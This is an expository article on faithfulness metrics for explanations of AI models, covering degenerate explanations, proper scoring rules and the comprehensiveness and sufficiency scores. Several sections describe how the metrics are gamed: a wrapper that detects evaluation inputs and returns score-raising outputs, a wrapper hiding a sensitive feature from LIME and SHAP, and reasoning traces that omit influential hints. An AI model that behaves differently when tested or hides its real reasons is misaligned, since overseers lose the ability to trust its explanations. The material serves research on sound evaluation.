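# Explanation faithfulness metrics that degenerate explanations cannot game

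## What a faithful explanation is, and how an explanation can be empty

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gave a particular output. A faithfulness metric is a numerical score meant to measure how well that account matches what the model does. Developers use these metrics to choose between explanation methods, and some researchers now train models to score well on them. But many of the metrics also give high scores to explanations that are empty, evasive or unrelated to the model's behaviour.

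A model here is a function that takes an input with several features and returns a prediction. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation broadly, as the information the user gets from the model. For example, a hypothetical lending model reads four features of an application: debt, length of credit history, income and postcode. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses any application that scores above 0.5. Every application starts at 0.1. The model adds 0.7 if the applicant has high debt, a short credit history or both, adds 0.1 if income is low, and ignores the postcode. An applicant with high debt, a short history and a low income scores 0.9, so the bank refuses the loan.

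The explanation could take several forms. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its influence on the score. A rationale marks some features as important, without numbers; for a model that reads text, it usually highlights words. A language model can also write a self-explanation, its own account of why it gave the answer. Another form is a reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the text a language model writes before answering. Researchers introduced reasoning traces mainly to get better answers, as Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so it is an open question whether they also work as explanations.

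### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work often conflated the two. The explanation "your income is too low" in a letter to the applicant is plausible, but it reflects the lending model's reasoning poorly, because the same applicant with a comfortable income would score 0.8 and the bank would still refuse.

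An explanation can be plausible and useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours parts of a text, supposedly to show which ones mattered to the model. It colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking explanations more, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. But the colours have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, so users' better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

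Developers usually cannot check an explanation against the model's true reasons, because they can read every parameter of a neural network but the parameters are not labelled with reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to compare against. The right answers to the task are no substitute, since a model's mistakes need explaining too. Six years later, Sun still describes the model's reasoning as having no observable ground truth. Researchers can get round this in special cases. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests metrics on models altered so that it is known which explanations are faithful. Sun worries that the results of other tests with a constructed ground truth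 stay tied to particular tasks, and this probably applies here as well.

Most metrics rely on the model's behaviour. According to Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, the common method is to change the model's input and see how the prediction changes. The changed input is called a counterfactual input. They doubt that this method should be called a measure of faithfulness. They argue that many such tests measure only whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another, because the tests never check that the same internal computation produced both the answer and the explanation. Behavioural tests also assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Taken literally, this is false, since two programs can sort a list identically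 by different methods. But an applicant who wants to know what would have changed a bank's decision is asking about behaviour. Counterfactual behaviour is a narrower target than "true reasoning", but it is much easier to test because anyone who can query the model can check the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs.

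### What a metric has to settle first

Metrics that all claim to measure faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace this to three choices, and they write a metric as

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,\big]$$

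where *e* is the explanation, *x* the input and *s* the model's score. The comparison distribution ν decides which changed inputs the metric tests, and how often. For each comparison ω, the assessment rule ℓ turns the model's response into a mark for the explanation. The aggregation rule 𝒜 combines the marks into one number, usually by taking their mean and occasionally by computing a correlation.

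Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics for attributions and rationales in this form, and sort them into three families. Correspondence metrics take the numbers in an attribution as predictions of how far the score will move when features change. Dependence metrics disturb the features that the explanation picks out, and reward a large change in the score. Retained-support metrics do the reverse: they keep the chosen features and remove the others, or disturb only the others, and reward a score that stays high. (Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two widely used scores for highlighted words, belong to the dependence and retained-support families respectively.)

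The lending model shows how much these can differ. Suppose we remove a feature by replacing it with its value for a typical approved applicant, who has low debt, a long history and a comfortable income, and so scores 0.1. The refused applicant scores 0.9 before any features are removed.

| Rationale | Fall in score when the named features are replaced (dependence: larger is better) | Fall in score when only the named features are kept (retained support: smaller is better) |
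|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Income | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Debt and credit history | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| All four features | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The two metrics rank the top two rows in opposite orders. Replacing the debt changes nothing, because the short credit history triggers the same penalty, so a dependence metric ranks "income" above "debt". A retained-support metric ranks "debt" far above "income", because high debt is enough for a refusal by itself. Both rankings are correct, because the debt was sufficient for the refusal even though the refusal did not depend on it.

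The main point of Shanklin and colleagues is that a rationale alone does not determine which claim is being made about the model, so it cannot be scored until someone specifies that claim. The same is true of an attribution, which a reader can take as a set of predictions, a ranking, or a way of selecting the top few features. They conclude that people should choose a metric by asking which claim suits the explanation's use, rather than look for a single correct metric.

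Even with the claim fixed, a metric's result depends on the comparison distribution. Consider an attribution that gives income 0.1 and everything else zero. If a correspondence metric replaces one feature at a time, this attribution predicts all four changes exactly, even though it gives no weight to debt or credit history, which together account for 0.7 of the score. The error shows up only when the metric replaces both at once.

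The choice of claim and comparisons explains much of the disagreement between metrics, but not the bottom row of the table. The rationale in that row includes all four features, and it gets the best possible score from both families of metrics even though the model ignores one of those features, the postcode.

### Degenerate explanations

That rationale is a degenerate explanation, meaning one that conveys little or nothing true about how the output depends on the input but may still score well. A few such explanations come up repeatedly.

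The simplest degenerate explanation is the whole input. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures of faithfulness, both based on whether inputs that share an explanation also share a prediction. In the paper's experiment on film reviews, highlighting every word was perfectly faithful (1.0) by definition, since no two reviews had the same explanation. The paper's estimator returned 0.0, because it gives credit only to explanations that occur more than once. That is a sensible precaution, but it would also give zero to a truthful explanation that happened to be unique. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) examines a test for self-explanations that inserts a word into the input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. Repeating the entire input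 verbatim gives 0% unfaithfulness on this test, whatever the model does, while an empty explanation gives 100%.

Another empty explanation lists every possible factor as a reason without copying the text: "we took into account your debt, your credit history, your income and where you live." Nobody can fault this letter for leaving something out. Siegel and colleagues conclude that a useful explanation has to mention the features that made a difference and omit those that didn't.

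A constant explanation is the same for every input. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, show that it is optimal for sensitivity, a measure of how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Its sensitivity is zero, the best possible value. Sensitivity measures stability rather than faithfulness, and Yeh and colleagues call the constant explanation vacuous. But Jacovi and Goldberg found that part of the literature treats stability as a sign of faithfulness, and a benchmark built on that assumption would reward the constant explanation.

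Other degenerate explanations convey the model's answer but nothing about the reasons for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that highlights a full stop whenever its prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The punctuation had no influence on the prediction, but anyone who knows the code can tell the label from the highlighted mark. A metric that measures whether the prediction can be recovered from the explanation will give these explanations a perfect score.

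An explanation that restates the answer needs no code to reveal it. "We refused the loan because the application did not meet our criteria for approval" lets any reader predict the refusal. *RORA* (2024), a paper on evaluating free-text explanations, warns that a bad explanation can score very high by restating the answer when the metric measures how much the explanation helps predict the label.

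The last case is an explanation that omits the deciding factor. It can be fluent and specific, and every sentence in it can be true. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a lender who refuses someone because of a protected characteristic such as race, then cites an innocuous reason. Reasoning traces raise a similar suspicion when a hint that researchers add to the question changes the model's answer but the trace never mentions it. Omission is harder to interpret than the other cases, though. Sun reports a 2026 objection that a trace may omit an influential hint because the model had a limited budget for writing the trace and left it incomplete. The lending model's letter about low income also omits the deciding factor, and the dependence metric in the table ranked it above a letter about debt.

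### Three routes to a higher score

Gaming a metric means raising the score without making the explanation more faithful. The obvious way is to change the explanation, as in all the examples above, and this can happen without anyone intending it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns that models trained on a faithfulness metric might learn whatever raises the score in the cases the metric covers. If they are also trained on human approval, they might learn to explain themselves faithfully except when people would object to their real reasons. This is a prediction rather than an observed result, but those are the cases an auditor cares about most.

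A second way to game a metric is to change the model and leave the explanation alone. Hsia and colleagues exploit the fact that a test input with most of its words deleted looks nothing like an ordinary document. Their wrapper around the model detects these inputs and returns whatever output raises the score. The wrapped model scores much higher, even though its predictions and explanations on ordinary inputs are the same as before.

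The remaining way an empty explanation can score well depends on the reader, the person or model that sees the explanation and predicts what the explained model will do. Some metrics score an explanation by how accurate those predictions are. If the reader trains alongside the system that writes the explanations, it can learn, for example, that a comma means the model will refuse. The explanation then greatly improves that reader's predictions but would not help anyone else. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) removes one version of this problem by asking the reader about counterfactual inputs and by showing it the model's original answer with or without the explanation, so an explanation that only restates the answer gives the reader no new information.

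(An evaluator can cheat as well. According to *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), faithfulness metrics have at least three settings that someone must choose, and a favourable choice can flatter a favoured method. The remedy there is to fix the settings in advance, which does nothing about the other three routes.)

A metric can also fail when nobody is gaming it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) checked an existing metric for reasoning traces against human labels. The metric scored a faithful trace higher than an unfaithful one only about 35% of the time, which is below chance. Human labels are weak evidence of faithfulness, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave, but the metric also favored unfaithful traces when the researchers defined the labels by intervening on hints in the question.

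Hsia and colleagues require that, for any metric used as a benchmark, concerted efforts to raise the score also bring real improvement. Applying this standard to a faithfulness metric means asking which explanations get the highest possible score, and whether any of them are degenerate. A metric can rank most honest explanations sensibly and still fail if a form letter or a comma also gets the top score. Forecasters solved a similar problem long ago with strictly proper scoring rules, under which only reporting one's true belief gets the best expected score. Can anyone build a faithfulness metric that likewise gives its highest score only to explanations that track how the model would behave if its input were different?

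## How scoring rules reward truthful reports

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast based on the outcome that followed. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the subject to 1950, when Glenn Brier looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". In 1956 John McCarthy stated the condition that such a rule has to meet. An explanation also yields forecasts if someone can use it to predict how a model will respond to a changed input, and the model's response is then the outcome.

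### Proper and strictly proper rules

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7 but can report any number. A linear scoring rule gives the forecaster a score equal to the probability they reported for whatever happened, so a report of *p* scores *p* if it rains and 1 − *p* if it stays dry. An honest report of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but a report of 1.0 scores 0.70 because it gets a full point whenever it rains. Under this rule, anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not gets the highest average score by reporting 1.0.

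Squared error, also known as the Brier score, penalizes a report by the square of its distance from the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. The honest report of 0.7 now has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a report of 1.0 has an average penalty of 0.30. For any report *p*, the expected penalty is 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)². The forecaster cannot avoid the 0.21, which comes from the uncertainty of the weather, but any departure from 0.7 adds to it.

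A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Write *S*(*p*, *y*) for the reward when the report is *p* and the outcome is *y*, and let *q* be the true belief. Then properness means

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[S(q,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[S(p,y)] \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

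and strict properness means that the two sides are equal only when *p* = *q*. (Some authors write scores as rewards and others as penalties. Squared error is a penalty, so its minus sign has to go in before it fits the formula.)

The linear rule is improper, although Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, grant that it has intuitive appeal. They also found that a criterion statisticians were using to choose between models is improper. It penalises a forecast for the squared error of its mean plus the forecast's own variance. Reporting a single value with no uncertainty brings that variance to zero, so a forecaster always scores best by doing this, whatever they believe.

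Rescaling a proper scoring rule can make it improper. Meteorologists often publish skill scores, which rescale a score so that a reference forecast (such as the historical average for the date) gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows. A faithfulness metric that divides by a baseline computed from the same outcomes could have the same flaw.

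The inequality also applies when the true distribution of outcomes, *q*, replaces the forecaster's belief. Reporting *q* gives the best average score in the long run, regardless of who reports it or why. Waghmare and Ziegel use this to fit statistical models, and they give a version for forecasts that depend on an input. If someone averages a strictly proper score over many inputs, the best forecast matches the true distribution of outcomes at almost every input, where "almost every" depends on how often each input occurs. Similarly, an explanation metric can determine what an explanation implies about the changed inputs that its comparison distribution tests, but not what it implies about the others.

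### The log score

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the honest report of 0.7 averages about −0.61, and a report of 0.9 averages −0.76. A report of 1.0 averages minus infinity, because it assigns zero probability to a dry day.

To see why honesty is best in general, write the expected score as a sum over outcomes, then subtract and add back the expected score of the honest report. What remains is

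$$\sum_i q_i \log p_i \;=\; -\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big)}_{\text{entropy of } q} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}}_{\text{KL divergence from } q \text{ to } p}$$

The entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is and does not depend on the report. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the log score is strictly proper. For the report of 0.9, the entropy is 0.61 and the divergence is 0.15, so the expected score is −(0.61 + 0.15) = −0.76, as above.

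The log score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that happened. The linear rule does too, but it is not proper. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by Bernardo that, for forecasts of a continuous quantity and under some regularity conditions, the only proper rules with this property are essentially log scores. EVAL-X, a metric for rationales, relies on the log score.

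### Convex functions and the value of information

The expected score under any strictly proper rule splits into an unavoidable part and a penalty for misreporting, as it does for the log score. Let *G*(*q*) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes an event has probability *q*. For squared error, negated so that higher scores are better, *G*(*q*) = −*q*(1 − *q*). This function is bowl-shaped, with a value of zero when the forecaster is certain either way and a minimum at *q* = 0.5.

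The main theorem about scoring rules says that the bowl determines the rule. *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (2013) credits McCarthy with stating it in 1956 and Hendrickson and Buehler with proving it in 1971. Savage published a version in 1971 as well, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a simpler and more general one. For a yes-or-no event, leaving aside some conditions about infinite scores, a rule is proper if and only if

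$$S(p,y) = G(p) + G'(p)\,(y-p)$$

for some convex function *G*, and strictly proper if and only if *G* is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches. (*G′* is the slope; at a corner, any slope that keeps the line below the curve will do.)

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the formula with a picture of the bowl and its tangent line at the report *p*. The line's height at the right-hand edge is the score if it rains, and its height at the left-hand edge is the score if it stays dry. If a forecaster with belief *q* reports *p*, the expected score is the line's height at *q*. The bowl is strictly convex, so it lies above each tangent except at the point of contact, and only a report of *q* gives the highest expected score. Under squared error, a forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 1.0 has an expected score of −0.30, the height of the tangent at 0.7.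 Reporting 0.7 would give −0.21, the height of the curve there, so exaggerating lowers the expected score by 0.09.

The honest forecaster's expected score under the linear rule, *p*² + (1 − *p*)², is also a bowl-shaped curve. But the line through the two payoffs for a report of 0.7 has a slope of 0.4, while the curve's slope at that point is 0.8. The line therefore crosses the curve instead of just touching it, so a dishonest report can have a higher expected score than an honest one.

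Accuracy gives one point if the outcome given the higher probability occurs, and zero otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 scores 0.7 on average by reporting 0.7, and the same by reporting 0.51 or 1.0. Accuracy is proper because no report scores better on average than an honest one, but it is not strictly proper because other reports score equally well. Its *G* is the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*, which forms a V, and the tangent at any report on one arm runs along that whole arm.

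The shape of *G* also determines how much a forecaster gains from more information. Suppose the forecaster buys a barometer. Its reading raises the probability of rain to 0.9 on a third of days and lowers it to 0.6 on the rest, so the average is still 0.7. With honest reports, the expected squared error falls from 0.21 to (0.09 + 2 × 0.24)/3 = 0.19. The result is general because the average height of a convex curve at several points is never below its height at the average of those points. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) cites a broader version by Holzmann and Eulert, which shows that forecasts that make correct use of more information have a lower expected loss.

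Accuracy stays at 0.70 with the barometer because rain is still more likely than not every day. Similarly, an explanation can teach a reader something true about a model without raising accuracy, if the reader would have guessed the same decisions anyway. A strictly proper score still improves on average if the reader's probabilities move toward the true ones. However, a strictly proper rule rewards any information about the outcome, including a punctuation code for the model's answer, so excluding such codes also requires choosing the right outcome to predict.

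### Asking for one number

Most explanations give less than a whole probability distribution, such as how much a feature lowers the score or whether the decision would change. The equivalent in forecasting is asking a forecaster for a single figure.

Suppose tomorrow will be dry with probability 0.6 and will otherwise bring 10 mm of rain. Under squared error, the best report is the mean, 4 mm, which has an expected penalty of 24, compared with 40 for a report of 0 mm. Under absolute error, the best report is the median, 0 mm, which has an expected penalty of 4.0, compared with 4.8 for a report of 4 mm. Raising the report from 0 to 1 mm adds 1 mm of error with probability 0.6 and removes 1 mm with probability 0.4, so the expected absolute error rises.

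A request for a "best guess" is therefore incomplete. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly this can go with a simulation of a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. The statistician in the simulation knows the process that generates the prices and always reports the true mean for the next day. The optimist always says 5 and the pessimist always says 0.05. Lower numbers are better in this table:

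| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the outcome | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only under squared error. Under each of the other three scores, a constant forecast, similar to the constant explanations in the previous section, does better. The statistician loses there because the forecasts are means, and those scores reward other quantities. When Gneiting added a forecaster who tailors each report to the score in use, that forecaster did at least as well as everyone else on every score. When the score was the error as a share of the outcome, this required forecasting 0.0000000001 every day.

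A property is a quantity computed from a probability distribution, such as its mean, median or most likely value. A score elicits a property if, for every distribution under consideration, the property's true value is the only report with the best expected score. A property is elicitable if some score elicits it. According to Gneiting, the idea goes back to unpublished work by Osband in 1985, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the term "elicitable" in 2008. Squared error elicits the mean, so it suits attributions that predict an average change in a model's output. When there are finitely many outcomes and one is most likely, accuracy elicits that outcome. Accuracy could not separate 0.51 from 1.0 because both reports make rain the more likely outcome, but accuracy may be enough for someone who only needs to know the model's most likely decision.

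Osband also found a test that can show a property is not elicitable. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, every mixture of the two must also have that value. A report's expected score under a mixture is a weighted average of its expected scores under the two distributions, so a report that is best under both is also best under the mixture. In mathematical terms, the level sets of an elicitable property, each containing all the distributions that share one value, are convex.

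The variance fails this test. If one forecaster is certain of 0 mm of rain and another is certain of 10 mm, both forecasts have a variance of zero. A forecast that gives each amount an even chance has a variance of 25. Any score that made "zero" the best report for both certain forecasters would also make it the best report for the unsure one, so no score can elicit the variance alone.

A strictly proper scoring rule can elicit the variance if the forecaster also reports the mean. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, start with the mean of the outcome and the mean of its square, which squared error elicits together. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, here 50 − 25 = 25. Each pair of mean and variance corresponds to exactly one pair of those two averages, so the mean and variance can be elicited jointly.

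The elicitation complexity of a property is the smallest number of values a forecaster must report so that a score can elicit them and someone can compute the property from them. Without a restriction on the reports, every property would have a complexity of one, because a single real number can encode an entire probability distribution in its infinitely many digits. Frongillo and Kash therefore restrict the reports to identifiable properties. A property is identifiable if some function of the reported value and the outcome averages to zero exactly when the value is correct, as "outcome minus *r*" does when *r* is the mean. Under this restriction, they prove that the variance has a complexity of two. A property can fail Osband's test and still have a complexity of one. For example, the square of the mean fails the test, but a forecaster needs to report only the mean, which can then be squared.

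An explanation that states how much a model's output varies when a feature changes makes a claim about spread. A metric that scores this claim against one response at a time cannot make the truth the unique best report unless the explanation also gives the average response. But unlike weather forecasters, who see only one outcome for each day, researchers can query a model repeatedly. Frongillo and Kash note that scores that use several independent outcomes can elicit the variance as a single reported number. For instance, half the squared difference between two independent outcomes averages to the variance, so scoring the report by its squared error against that quantity rewards reporting the true variance.

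### Ranking reports that are all wrong

Strict properness identifies the best report but does not determine how to rank the others. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, draw a related distinction between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality. Ranking imperfect reports is most of the problem for explanations, because hardly any explanation is strictly faithful. Fissler and Ziegel (2017), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, state that a score that elicits a property justifies comparing two forecasts only if one of them is the true value.

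It also helps if a score for a single number is order-sensitive, meaning that whenever one report lies between the truth and another report, the one in between has an expected score at least as good. Fissler and Ziegel explain that for a property that varies continuously, a score that elicits it is also order-sensitive under mild conditions. This can fail for properties with separate values, such as the most likely outcome. Suppose the chance of no rain is 0.5, of light rain 0.1 and of heavy rain 0.4. The most likely outcome is "no rain", and "light rain" lies between it and "heavy rain", but accuracy gives "heavy rain" an expected score of 0.40 and "light rain" 0.10.

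"Between" is less clear when a report contains several numbers, and Fissler and Ziegel compare three definitions. Componentwise order-sensitivity, which is close to what Lambert and colleagues called accuracy-rewarding, requires the score not to get worse when some numbers move closer to their true values and none moves further away. An attribution that is closer than its rival on debt but further off on income could therefore rank above or below it. The second definition requires the score not to get worse when the whole report moves in a straight line towards the truth. The strictest requires the score to rank all reports by their distance from the truth, as squared error summed over a list of means does for ordinary straight-line distance.

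Scoring rules can disagree about which of two wrong reports is better even when each report is a single number, because the reports can lie on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the true chance of rain is 10%, but a text alert has room for only one of two stock phrases. Readers take "rain very unlikely" to mean 1% and "small chance of rain" to mean 25%. Under squared error, 1% scores better, with an excess penalty of 0.0081 compared with 0.0225 for 25%. Under the log score, 25% scores better, with a divergence of 0.07 compared with 0.14 for 1%. Both rules are strictly proper, so 10% would have had the best expected score under either one if the alert had allowed it.

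A theorem by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, explains the difference. If many users each take an umbrella when the forecast exceeds a personal threshold, a proper rule for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted sum of the losses from their bad decisions. The report of 1% misleads users whose thresholds lie between 1% and 10%, and the report of 25% misleads those between 10% and 25%. Squared error weights all thresholds equally. The log score puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, so it penalizes the report of 1% more than the report of 25%. Someone who knows which decisions people will make with the forecasts can choose a rule on that basis.

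Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinitely many outcomes, and Patton finds the same problem in forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, the forecasts by Federal Reserve staff beat those in a survey of professionals, which beat those in a survey of consumers. The rankings switch under other scores that also elicit the mean but penalize errors in one direction more heavily. Patton proves that all scores for the mean agree when one forecaster has all the other's information and more, and both use correct models with no estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the choice of score can change the ranking.

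Gneiting advised evaluators either to announce the score in advance or to name the property they want. Patton argues that naming the property is generally not enough and that forecasters need to know the exact score. Patton's advice seems to fit explanations better, since the conditions under which different scores agree will rarely hold. Fissler and Ziegel add that evaluators should fix the score before they look at the data.

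A length limit on explanations has the same effect as the stock phrases. Suppose the letter to the refused applicant in the lending example has room for only one fact. Letter A says that a comfortable income would lower the score by 0.1. Letter B says that low debt and a long credit history together would lower it by 0.7. Both are true, and the reader assumes that any change the letter leaves out would have no effect. A metric tests the income change in 90% of cases and the joint change to debt and history in the other 10%. Under squared error, letter A has an average error of 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049 and letter B has 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so B scores better. Under absolute error, A has an average of 0.07 and B has 0.09, so A scores better. A letter with both facts would have no error under either score, for any mix of the two tests. When only one fact fits, the better letter depends on the score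 and on the mix. Letter A would also score better under squared error if the metric tested income in more than 98% of cases.

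## Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for highlighted words

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the most widely used faithfulness scores for highlighted words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined them for a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Comparing an explanation with those marks tests only its plausibility, so the benchmark also needed a test that runs the model.

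Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for a text *x*. Call the highlighted words *r*, and the text without them *x*∖*r*. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's predicted probability when the highlighted words are removed. Higher is better, because a large drop means the prediction depends on those words. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, so a lower score means they retain more of the support for the prediction, which is better. Hsia and colleagues use the short film review "I like this movie. The acting is great." as an example. A model gives it a 0.7 probability of being positive. Without the highlighted words the probability falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave 0.65, sufficiency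 would be 0.05.

Both scores need a limit on the length of the highlighted text, to rule out highlighting all of it. For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues rank the words by attribution value and average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They adapted this from an image test by Samek and colleagues, who removed regions of a picture in order of importance. Deletion and insertion curves for images work similarly. For a deletion curve, an evaluator blanks out pixels, starting with the most important, and plots the model's confidence. A fast fall in confidence leaves a small area under the curve, which counts as a good result. An insertion curve starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

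Researchers still rely on both text scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to judge explanations of large language models, and Sun uses versions that replace words with a mask token instead of deleting them. However, DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and did not claim that their metrics were the best available.

### A wrapper that raises the scores

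Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better for both scores, and then add them:

$$\big[f(x) - f(x\setminus r)\big] + \big[f(r) - f(x)\big] = f(r) - f(x\setminus r)$$

The model's confidence on the original text cancels out. The two remaining terms are probabilities, so the sum lies between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 only if the model is certain of its label when it sees the highlighted words alone and gives that label zero probability when it sees the rest. In the film review, the sum is 0.65 − 0.4 = 0.25. This number depends on the model's outputs for two fragments of text that no reviewer would write, and its output on the real review only determines which label to follow.

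This makes the wrapper from the first section possible. Hsia and colleagues train a second model, a detector, to classify an input as an ordinary text, a set of highlighted words, or a text with its highlights removed. In the last two cases, the detector also identifies the label that the original model predicted. The wrapper passes ordinary texts to the original model. It returns a probability of 1 for "positive" when it receives the words highlighted for "positive", and 0 when it receives the text without them. This raises the comprehensiveness of the highlights in the film review from 0.3 to 0.7.

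Hsia and colleagues tried this with four ways of choosing the top 10% of words. Attention picks the words with the largest attention weights. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on many altered copies of the text. The last method picks words at random. The table gives scores before and after wrapping for film reviews (Movies) and yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ).

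| Highlights | Movies: comprehensiveness | Movies: sum | BoolQ: comprehensiveness | BoolQ: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.80 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.74 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 1.00 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

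The sums for the wrapped models fall short of 1 mainly because the detector makes mistakes. For LIME on BoolQ, where the detector is 99.8% accurate, the sum reaches 1.00. Most of the gain comes from comprehensiveness, which had more room to rise. On Movies, the original model's confidence still averaged 77.7% after the highlighted words were removed, since a long review usually contains plenty of other evidence.

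The result for random highlights is the most worrying. With the wrapper, they get a sum of 0.77 on Movies, while the best unwrapped method, LIME, gets 0.37. The random rows for Movies and BoolQ are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error, so one of them is probably wrong. But wrapped random highlights also beat the best unwrapped method on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset whose rows are all distinct, by 0.47 to 0.11.

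Slack and colleagues had built a similar wrapper in 2020 to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP (another attribution method, which averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the others). Their wrapper changed the explanations rather than the scores. (Hsia and colleagues also found a way to game EVAL-X, a metric that uses a separate evaluator model.)

### Searching for the best-scoring words

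Building a wrapper takes deliberate effort, but anyone can search for high-scoring highlights without changing the model. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) say that an explanation solves a metric if no other explanation of the same input scores higher. They ask why researchers invent explanation methods and then test them on comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead of searching for the solution directly.

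Their search ranks the words one position at a time. It starts with each possible first word, keeps the 100 best-scoring options, tries every second word after each, and so on. This works because the score depends only on the ranking and is a sum over positions, so a partial ranking has a partial score. Zhou and Shah tested the search on film review sentences with an average of 19 words. It reached a combined score of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for random rankings. A version that kept only one option at each step scored 0.697, still higher than LIME, and took about a ninth of the time.

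Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, had already found that a much cruder search does well. They drew highlights at random, scored each one and kept the best. A single random highlight is a poor explanation, but the best of a thousand can score well. With the same computing budget, this search beat LIME, a purpose-built explanation method, on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

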